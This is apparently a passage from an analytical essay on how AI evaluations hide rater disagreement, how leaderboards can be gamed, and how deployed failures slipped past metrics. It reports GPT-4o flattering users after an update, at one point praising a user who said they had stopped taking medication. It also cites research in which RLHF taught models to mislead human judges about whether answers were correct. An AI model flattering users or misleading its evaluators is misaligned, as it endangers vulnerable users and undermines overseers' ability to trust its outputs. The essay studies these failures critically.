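A summary score can also hide disagreement among raters. Many metrics compare a model's output with one correct label per item, which companies often choose by majority vote. Suppose five people each judge 100 comments as toxic or acceptable, and they all agree on 60 but split three to two on the other 40. A program that predicts every majority label scores 100% but matches only 84% of the individual judgements.

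Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, measured this effect on programs that classify online comments and similar material. To separate genuine opinions from slips, they estimated how often a label differs from the one that person would usually give. They based this estimate on changes in people's answers where a dataset included repeated questions, and approximated it from the pattern of labels across people and items where it didn't. They then compared each prediction with every rater's estimated usual opinion instead of a single majority label.

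On a popular test for detecting toxic comments, this adjustment lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.73. The score, known as ROC AUC, is the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Even a program that predicted every majority label correctly would score only 0.73 after the adjustment. The adjustment made little difference to tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where people mostly agree.

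The programs in the study are obsolete, but a better model would face the same limit of 0.73 if it still had to give everyone the same verdict, because the limit comes from disagreement among people. A similar limit probably applies to some ratings of chatbots. The HealthBench physicians, for example, often disagreed, so a model that matched every majority label would still contradict many of them.

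Raters can be especially divided over rare labels. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement score of 92%. A majority of raters labelled 5% of the tweets as hate speech, and all the raters chose that label for 1.3%, so they disagreed on about three-quarters of the tweets that a majority labelled as hate speech.

The adjusted score shows that raters disagreed, but not who is right. In the panel of four generalists and a pharmacist, the pharmacist's objection would count as one opinion in five, so a program that called the warfarin answer safe would score 80% on that item instead of 100%.

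*Jury Learning*, a later method, lets the people who run a classifier choose which groups' opinions count and in what proportion. In a field test, practitioners put together diverse juries that changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. For questions of offence or taste, this makes an otherwise hidden choice explicit. For a question about a drug interaction, it would help only if someone recognised the need to include pharmacists.

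### More answers or more raters

A company with money for 1,000 ratings can have one person rate each of 1,000 answers, or 100 people rate each of ten. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research used simulations to find out which split more reliably distinguishes a better model from a worse one (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, *Forest vs Tree*, 2025).

They fitted their simulator to real collections of ratings, including judgements of toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. It simulated ratings from people and outputs from two models, one of which they had made worse by a known amount. They then varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item, and tested whether the difference between the models was statistically significant.

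The best split depended on the metric. Accuracy measures how often a model's output matches the most common human rating. Total variation compares the whole spread of responses. For instance, if 60% of people and 90% of a model's responses call a comment toxic, the total variation is 30 points. The table gives the smallest budget at which each metric detected the difference. The number in brackets is how many raters per item gave the strongest result.

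| Ratings | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive language, 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job-related tweets, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job-related tweets, change of job | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five cases. The exception had 12 possible labels, so a few raters may not have been enough to identify the most common one. For total variation, dozens or hundreds of raters per item worked best.

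Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that evaluations often need more than ten. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* overstates this as a general minimum of ten. A company that only wants to know how often its model matches the majority would usually do better to have more answers rated than to add raters for each answer.

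The budgets for total variation also cover few items. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover about eight comments, and 250 at 240 per item cover one. If 1% of traffic is questions about drug interactions, a random sample of eight answers has less than an 8% chance of including one on that topic. Eight items may be enough to show that two models differ on those items, but they are a poor basis for claims about everything users ask.

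Pandita and colleagues also calculated how precisely each split measured the difference. For total variation, the confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight raters per item, far fewer than gave the strongest statistical significance. A company that wants to know how large a difference is may therefore need a different split from one that only wants to detect it.

These results come from a simulator. The researchers did not check them by collecting new ratings, which they say was beyond their budget, and they did not explore other ways a model might become worse. A later paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounts for individual raters' habits and finds that studies need larger budgets than they otherwise appear to. This makes sense because a strict rater is strict about everything she rates, so her ratings are not independent.

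Earlier work on translation reached a conclusion closer to the accuracy results. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reported that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of translation systems than rating half as many documents twice.

### Fragile leaderboards

The best-known summary scores in AI come from Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model. Models with adjacent ranks may differ by only a few points, so small advantages can change their order.

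In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) objected to letting companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. Even if all the versions are equally good, some will get lucky votes, so the highest score will tend to be too high. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be too high by about 6 points on average when there are two equally good versions, and by about 20 when there are 27.

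The researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can still benefit from ordinary noise if it can choose the higher score.

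The size of the advantage is more disputed. Singh and colleagues reported the results of their simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending LMArena, the simulation just drew random numbers with an arbitrary spread. LMArena put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports its figure. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical entries would score about 14 points too high on average.

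LMArena also argued that new votes after release erase the advantage, which they do, but gradually. If a model has 3,000 votes from testing and 11 extra points from luck, another 2,000 fair votes would still leave it with nearly 7 of those points. LMArena promised that if a model's maker had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

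Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an unfair advantage. LMArena considers it useful for a company to find out which version people prefer when the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues object that a company with many attempts can beat one that has a better family of models but submits only once. LMArena replied that any provider may test as many versions as its capacity allows, under a policy published in March 2024. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena has an interest in defending the leaderboard. Under the policy LMArena (2025) updated in September, the leaderboard lists only generally available models, and a public log records changes to the method.

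Removing a few votes can also change which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two models on Chatbot Arena.

The leaders were two versions of GPT-4, so the data are old. In both influential votes, one of the leaders lost to a model ranked below 40th. The Bradley–Terry formula gives these upsets more weight because a vote moves a model's score roughly in proportion to how unexpected the result was. A model that loses despite a predicted 95% chance of winning falls nearly twice as far as one that loses to an equal.

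The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and removing two at random would almost never have this effect. The result is also stronger evidence of a close race than of careless voters. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games swapped the top two teams in an NBA ranking, and bad refereeing isn't a plausible explanation for that. When two models are that close, the sensible conclusion is that the votes don't show which is better.

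MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert raters, was much more stable than Chatbot Arena. Changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 ratings. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert raters and the questions explain this. But when a language model rated the answers instead, changing the leader still required removing 40 of 2,400 ratings, a far larger share than on Chatbot Arena. The questions, or a wider gap between the top models, may therefore matter more than the experts.

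A ranking can also be stable under this test and still be wrong. If most voters prefer longer answers, a long-winded model's lead doesn't depend on any small group of votes, so removing any 2% of the votes won't change the ranking.

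## Deployed errors that good metrics missed

Errors that many users share can also help a faulty update reach the public. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users. Anthropic and Google have described faults that their tests missed for other reasons.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the release in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of the update, and OpenAI A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety with some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which employees came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

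OpenAI also runs what it calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model and judge how it comes across. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a milder account. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. If the team had already identified the problem, though, OpenAI overruled a more specific diagnosis than its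 own account describes.

OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it, although Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022. HH's good scores on other qualities were therefore little evidence of whether it flattered people. The A/B test was misleading because users tend to rate sycophantic answers higher, as Cheng and colleagues found in experiments. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' apparent approval, and it released HH on Friday 25 April.

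Users soon complained about unearned praise. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying report, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

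The A/B testers liked HH while the most vocal users hated it. These reactions are compatible because an average counts everyone equally, whereas complaints come mostly from the people who mind most. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and compliments that please at first may well grate when repeated. But HH also did better on daily return visits, which take longer to measure than a thumbs up, so waiting a little longer might not have exposed the fault.

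### How users' clicks affected training

When training the April update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this could happen. Suppose that the total score for an answer is

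$$R = (1-w)R_{\text{main}} + wR_{\text{thumbs}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' clicks. The main signal scores a balanced answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, but the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. With $w = 0.3$, the balanced answer still leads by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.05 points.

Now suppose a separate change halves the main signal's preference for balance, from 0.2 points to 0.1. If users' clicks have no weight, the balanced answer still leads by 0.1. But with both changes, its lead becomes 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or −0.02, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this problem.

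OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It said that the changes, which also involved memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but "may have" tipped the balance toward sycophancy when combined, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the blunter finding that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal while leaving everything else the same, which would have been the best way to measure that signal's effect.

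### What OpenAI promised

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI described it as more balanced, and it probably was more balanced than HH. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to the Times, these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

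Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases suggest that the problem extended beyond one weekend, but they don't establish how many of the crises the flattery caused or which version was responsible.

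After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, to let interested users try a model before launch.

Outsiders have struggled to check these promises. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues. OpenAI evidently changed the model's behaviour, but that doesn't show that a tester's objection could now stop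 a release.

The commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a later case in which staff noticed odd behaviour before release. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins too often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal used to train a "Nerdy" personality, and removed that signal. In the part of the post reprinted by traeai, OpenAI explains that the habit crept in subtly, without a sharp drop in a test score that might have pointed to a particular change.

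GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found out why its models mentioned goblins so often. Employees noticed the problem as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but the released model still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This is a weak test of OpenAI's promise, because the mentions are mostly harmless and few people would want to stop a launch over them. A better test would be a case where employees noticed a model giving dangerous medical advice before its launch.

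### Faults in Claude that evaluations missed

Anthropic's case involves no mistake by raters. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, which made some of its answers worse between August and early September 2025:

- A routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- A configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code.
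- An error in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, sometimes removed the likeliest next word from consideration.

Before releasing changes, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance tests. Its engineers also do spot checks and try changes on small groups first. These checks missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The response would then pass a benchmark that marks only the final answer, even though a reader would have seen the mistake. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which random variation can hide a small decline.

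The routing error initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so an average could easily have hidden it, as it hid the drug interaction errors in the earlier slice calculation. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

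The errors affected some people much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages, and 0.8% of the messages go to the wrong servers. If the system routes every message independently, about a third of the people will have at least one message misrouted, and most of those will have only one or two. If it keeps each person on one server throughout, eight people will have all 50 messages misrouted and everyone else will have none. The overall share is the same, but those eight people will be much surer that something is wrong than people who had only one or two messages misrouted.

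Users first reported worse answers in early August. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation, and began investigating only late in the month, after they had persisted and become more frequent. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

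Anthropic fixed the faults and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems users reach and to build better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Users again noticed a decline before Anthropic had identified its causes in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes wildly different symptoms to three unrelated changes, each of which affected different users at different times. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the changes and the checks that preceded them:

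| Change | Checks before release | What users noticed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits | Less intelligent answers | 7 April |
| 26 March: old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use | Forgetfulness and repetition | 10 April |
| 16 April: limits on answer length | No decline found in several weeks of tests | Worse coding | 20 April |

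Anthropic's tests had measured a small loss of intelligence from the reduction in reasoning, so this wasn't really an error that the metrics missed. The company thought shorter waits were worth the loss, but many users disagreed, and it reversed its decision. With better measurement, it might have learned more about the size of the loss, but it would still have needed to hear from users whether they minded.

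The change of 26 March contained an ordinary programming mistake. Claude Code was supposed to clear a session's old reasoning once if the session had been idle for over an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn from then on, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was doing so. An internal experiment and a change to how the program displayed reasoning made the bug harder to reproduce. After users complained, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When the company later had two Claude models review the faulty code with the full context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

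A metric did help identify the third problem. Anthropic had told Claude to keep its final responses within 100 words unless the task needed more detail. During its investigation, Anthropic removed individual lines from these instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the length limits lowered performance by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed them immediately. This supports running more evaluations before release, although user complaints had prompted the investigation.

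Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, observed that the many complaints were based on real problems. Anthropic had promised better evaluations seven months earlier, but the new faults were in Claude Code's own settings and software, so they can't be used to judge whether Anthropic's checks on the underlying servers had improved. Anthropic now promised that more of its staff would use the same version as the public, that it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and that it would more gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence.

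### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Within weeks, one of these summaries suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and another advised people to eat rocks. That system is long out of date, but the case is still useful because Google described the tests the system had passed.

Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) lists the company's established search-rating programme and side-by-side comparisons among the tests. Google's post about the strange answers, *AI Overviews*, adds evaluations on typical queries and trials on a share of search traffic. Google said the summaries were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that quotes web pages. It also said people were more satisfied with their search results and spent longer on the pages they clicked.

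Google's AI summary answered the search "How many rocks should I eat?" using a satirical article republished on a geological software company's website, and it linked to that page. Google blamed a lack of serious pages on the subject. Hardly anyone had searched for this before the answer became famous, so a sample of typical searches would almost certainly have left it out. A rater who checked only whether the source supported the answer could have passed it, because the source did support it. To catch the error, the rater would also have had to recognize that the article was satire.

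Some raters had apparently encountered the general problem, whatever the average accuracy was. In the Guardian investigation that Casilli reprinted, a GlobalLogic worker recalled that people working on the model "weren't really that surprised", because they had seen a lot of "crazy stuff" that probably never reached the public. He was speaking more than a year later, when everyone knew what had happened, and he didn't claim to have warned Google about these particular answers.

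People found the strange answers while using the feature and shared screenshots online. Google removed some of the answers and made more than a dozen technical changes. It limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could offer misleading advice, and it tried to stop showing summaries for nonsensical questions. The worker remembered an immediate focus on quality, though colleagues' accounts of deadlines suggest it didn't last.

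Google also reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview produced a content policy violation. That figure covers harmful or obscene material but not ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong museum date, so it can't be used as an error rate.

### The 2026 accuracy test

The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to test whether Google's AI Overviews had become more accurate. Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times report, describes two rounds of 4,326 searches, in October 2025 and February 2026. Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 between the rounds. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers.

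| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers not fully supported by the cited sources | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported, as a share of all answers (calculated) | 54% | 40% |

The summaries became more accurate but harder to verify. Google would have seen a six-point improvement if it had counted all correct answers, but a fall of about 14 points if it had counted only correct answers that the linked pages fully supported. Oumi gives almost the same figure for February, with 39% of answers both correct and fully supported.

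Wrong answers could also look convincing. When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the AI Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. One of the pages it cited had no opening date, and its Wikipedia source mentioned both years. In another case, the AI Overview said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to a page that listed him as a member. A person could easily find the Yo-Yo Ma error by clicking the link, but would need another source to settle the museum's opening year.

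Many people probably don't check. Sabrina Ortiz, a technology reporter who covers AI, admits in her discussion of the test, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), that she usually trusts whatever Google's AI tells her. If she doesn't realise that an answer is wrong, Google can't learn of the mistake from her satisfaction or clicks.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Infostart, a Hungarian news site, reports that Google often relies instead on SimpleQA Verified, which has fewer, more carefully checked questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. Errors in the answer key would also affect both rounds, so they are unlikely to explain the six-point improvement.

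Google's complaint about the choice of questions is stronger. SimpleQA can show that one version answers difficult factual questions better than another, but not what share of all AI Overviews are correct. The Times report nevertheless extrapolates to tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. This calculation works only if every search produces an AI Overview and everyday questions are as difficult as SimpleQA's.

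Oumi also used language models to mark the answers. GPT-5 judged whether each summary matched the known correct answer, which is fairly easy. Oumi's own model had the harder task of judging whether the sources supported every claim. People checked that model's work on only 25 accurate summaries and found few mistakes. Oumi also didn't know exactly which text Google had given Gemini, so it could have marked a claim as unsupported when another part of the cited page supported it. The 56% is therefore less certain than the 91%.

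### False alarms and errors stopped before release

These cases are a poor guide to how often testers or complaining users are right when metrics look good. They became public because something went wrong. A company has little reason to write about an update that a tester disliked but that turned out well, and even less reason to describe every bad update that a test stopped.

Suppose that one update in 20 is bad, and that expert testers object to 80% of the bad updates. If they also object to 20% of the good ones, only about 17% of their objections will be correct. A company that blocked every update they objected to would hold back nearly five good updates for each bad one. If they instead object to only 5% of the good ones, about 46% of their objections will be correct. The public accounts of GPT-4o describe one objection that was right, which isn't enough to estimate how often testers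 object to bad updates or to good ones.

Some reported errors can be identified as false alarms. In 2024, people shared many faked screenshots of AI Overviews alongside real ones. The fakes included dangerous answers about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, which Google said had never appeared. If Google had changed its system in response to every screenshot, it would have been trying to fix some answers the system had not produced.

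Real complaints can also be misleading. Some people disliked GPT-5 because it seemed colder than GPT-4o, and they felt as if they had lost a friend. The experts who tested GPT-5 thought it was safer. OpenAI would have been wrong to respond to those complaints by restoring the old level of flattery. Users objected to both HH and GPT-5 because they disliked the new personality, and OpenAI could not have learned which group to follow by counting complaints.

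Metrics also seem to have stopped some errors. OpenAI used intelligence and safety scores to eliminate most of the candidates for the April update before users saw them. Some of those candidates may have had serious faults, while others may have been only a little worse. Google tested AI Overviews extensively before launch, and the GlobalLogic worker's remark about "crazy stuff" suggests that some bad answers never reached the public. The published accounts don't show how many errors were stopped in these ways.

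Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reports that after the glue episode, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, told staff that they shouldn't hold back features just because there might be occasional problems. That argument is reasonable for a rare, silly answer that most people will recognise and Google can quickly remove. It is much weaker for an update that might encourage someone to stop taking medication, because even a quick rollback may come too late for that person.

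The published cases also tend to involve errors that ordinary users can see. Users readily notice effusive praise, Thai characters in an English answer or advice to put glue on pizza, but they may not notice that confident advice about warfarin is dangerous. A test with an answer key, rather than user complaints, revealed the wrong date for the Bob Marley museum.

A company could get better evidence by recording its testers' concerns before every launch, along with the metrics and what happened afterwards. The records would need to include updates that went well and updates the company rejected. For some rejected updates with only minor suspected faults, the company could run a small trial with users who agreed to take part, and have experts check the answers. Without such trials, it would not learn how many of the updates it blocked were good.

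## Whether ratings change how a model behaves

If a company releases whichever version its raters prefer, their ratings determine what users get, even if it never trains a model on them. Google seems to deny training on its contractors' ratings. In the Guardian investigation that Casilli reprinted, Google called the ratings "one of many aggregated data points" that help it measure how well its systems work, and said they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

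A mistake that Google's raters share could mislead Google about Gemini. Gemini could also learn the mistake if Google trains it on the ratings, but not if Google uses them only for measurement.

### Google's statement and a court's finding

Nine days before the Guardian published that statement, the US District Court for the District of Columbia issued its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on what Google must do about its illegal monopoly in search. The court found that RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT, two models that help rank web pages, are trained mainly on a sample of search logs and scores from human raters. Google also uses those scores to measure the quality of its search results.

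Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, testified that RankEmbedBERT had a very strong impact, especially on rare queries. The court concluded that the RankEmbed models had directly contributed to Google's lead in quality, but it did not separate the effect of the raters' scores from the effect of users' clicks.

This finding concerns search ranking, not Gemini. The court heard that Google does not pre-train its base Gemini models on click-and-query data. The court also found only "sparse" evidence that Google uses such data to train Gemini for Search or the Gemini app. Google does use some "Search data" to train a model that helps write AI Overviews, but the plaintiffs never explained what that data was. The dispute was about users' clicks, so the opinion is not evidence either way about contractors' ratings of chatbot answers.

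The word "directly" is also ambiguous. In 2020, Sullivan wrote that a search rating does not directly affect how the rated page ranks. That can be true even if Google trains a model on many thousands of ratings and uses it to rank every page. Read the same way, the 2025 statement means only that no single rating changes a particular answer. A more natural reading is that Google does not train Gemini on these ratings at all. Google has not published anything that shows which reading is right.

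Ratings can change what users see under either reading. In 2019, Google ran 383,605 search quality tests and 62,937 side-by-side experiments with raters, and Sullivan credits this work with helping Google improve search. If raters tend to prefer assertive answers and Google launches the versions they prefer, users will get more assertive answers.

Google is more open about feedback from users. Under the *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its developer site, Google collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and votes between pairs of answers to help develop its products and "machine learning technologies". It records the prompt, the answers and the user's choice, which is all the data needed to train a reward model. The policy doesn't specify whether Google trains one on this data.

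### How errors enter a reward model

A reward model learns from comparisons by adjusting its scores to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the raters' choices. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give the standard loss for one comparison:

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

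The loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice. It is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores two points lower. Training reduces the total loss over all the comparisons, so when raters disagree, the resulting scores are a compromise.

Random errors weaken what the model learns. Suppose that raters who make no slips choose the correct answer with probability *p*, and that a fraction *f* of the ratings then flip at random. The share of ratings that favour the correct answer becomes

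$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as *f* is below one half, the share stays on the same side of 50%. For *p* = 80%, the results are:

| Ratings flipped at random | Ratings for the correct answer | Fitted gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 44% | −0.24 |

If fewer than half the ratings are flipped, the company can make up for the weaker signal by collecting more ratings, since more data gives a more precise estimate of a small gap.

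When raters share a liking for some trait, that trait raises an answer's score. Suppose that, for raters who check the facts, being correct is worth 1.4 points and sounding assertive is worth 0.8. A plain, correct answer then scores 0.6 points higher than an assertive, wrong one, and about 65% of these raters choose the correct answer. Their bias toward assertiveness is too small to reverse this result.

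Now suppose that half the raters run out of time and judge by tone alone. Only 31% of them choose the correct answer. Across both groups, the share choosing the correct answer falls to 48%, so the reward model learns to score the wrong answer slightly higher.

Ghafouri and colleagues list time pressure among the common failures of preference data, since it may lead raters to judge by superficial features. They also warn that routine exchanges, such as greetings, often produce ratings that reflect no real opinion. Such ratings mostly add noise, which is less harmful than systematic error. For answers with both strengths and weaknesses, they recommend collecting separate ratings for each quality or telling raters to put accuracy before fluency. In the example, that instruction would help only the raters who had time to check accuracy.

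### How training amplifies a preference

A reward model that slightly favours assertive answers can produce a language model that is assertive nearly all the time. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, because otherwise the language model may drift into strange text that happens to score well. If $p_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

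$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that a model gives assertive answers 10% of the time, and that raters choose an assertive answer over an equally good balanced one 60% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The odds of an assertive answer then grow as follows:

| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Assertive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
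| 0.2 | 7.6 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 87% |

In the last row, four raters in ten preferred the balanced answer, but users would get one only 13% of the time. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the 60% who preferred the other answer were counted accurately. Real training stops before it reaches the ideal result, and the reward model's scores are imperfect, so these percentages are only illustrative. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal may have had a similar effect in the GPT-4o update, although OpenAI never isolated that effect.

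Early experiments showed that training on ratings changes a model's behaviour. In 2022, labellers preferred answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on ratings, to answers from GPT-3, even when the GPT-3 model was much larger. InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on tests of truthfulness, so the labellers weren't responding only to style.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on reading questions and programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. After RLHF, people judged more of the answers correct, although the answers were no more likely to be correct, and they approved a larger share of the wrong ones. Raters with more time or better tools might have caught more of the errors, and the models are now old. But the experiment had answer keys, so the researchers could measure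 correctness separately from approval.

### Overused words

The words chatbots overuse seem to offer a simple test of whether raters' tastes end up in a model. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for these words by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. Unlike the Base version, the Instruct version had been trained partly on human preferences. For this, Meta used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

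Juzek and Ward gave the Base and Instruct versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the Base version's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct version's. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 and 124.9 times, respectively. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the Base version did, and all but one of them were also more frequent in its text than in the real, human-written second halves.

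This comparison shows that something in Meta's later training changed the vocabulary. The two versions also differ in instruction training and safety measures, though Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that either leads to overused words. They therefore tested whether people prefer text with such words.

Researchers had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded versions containing notorious words such as "realm", and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many of the favoured words and the other had few. Then they recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After removing people who failed attention checks, read too fast or answered too few questions, they had 4,039 ratings. Raters chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

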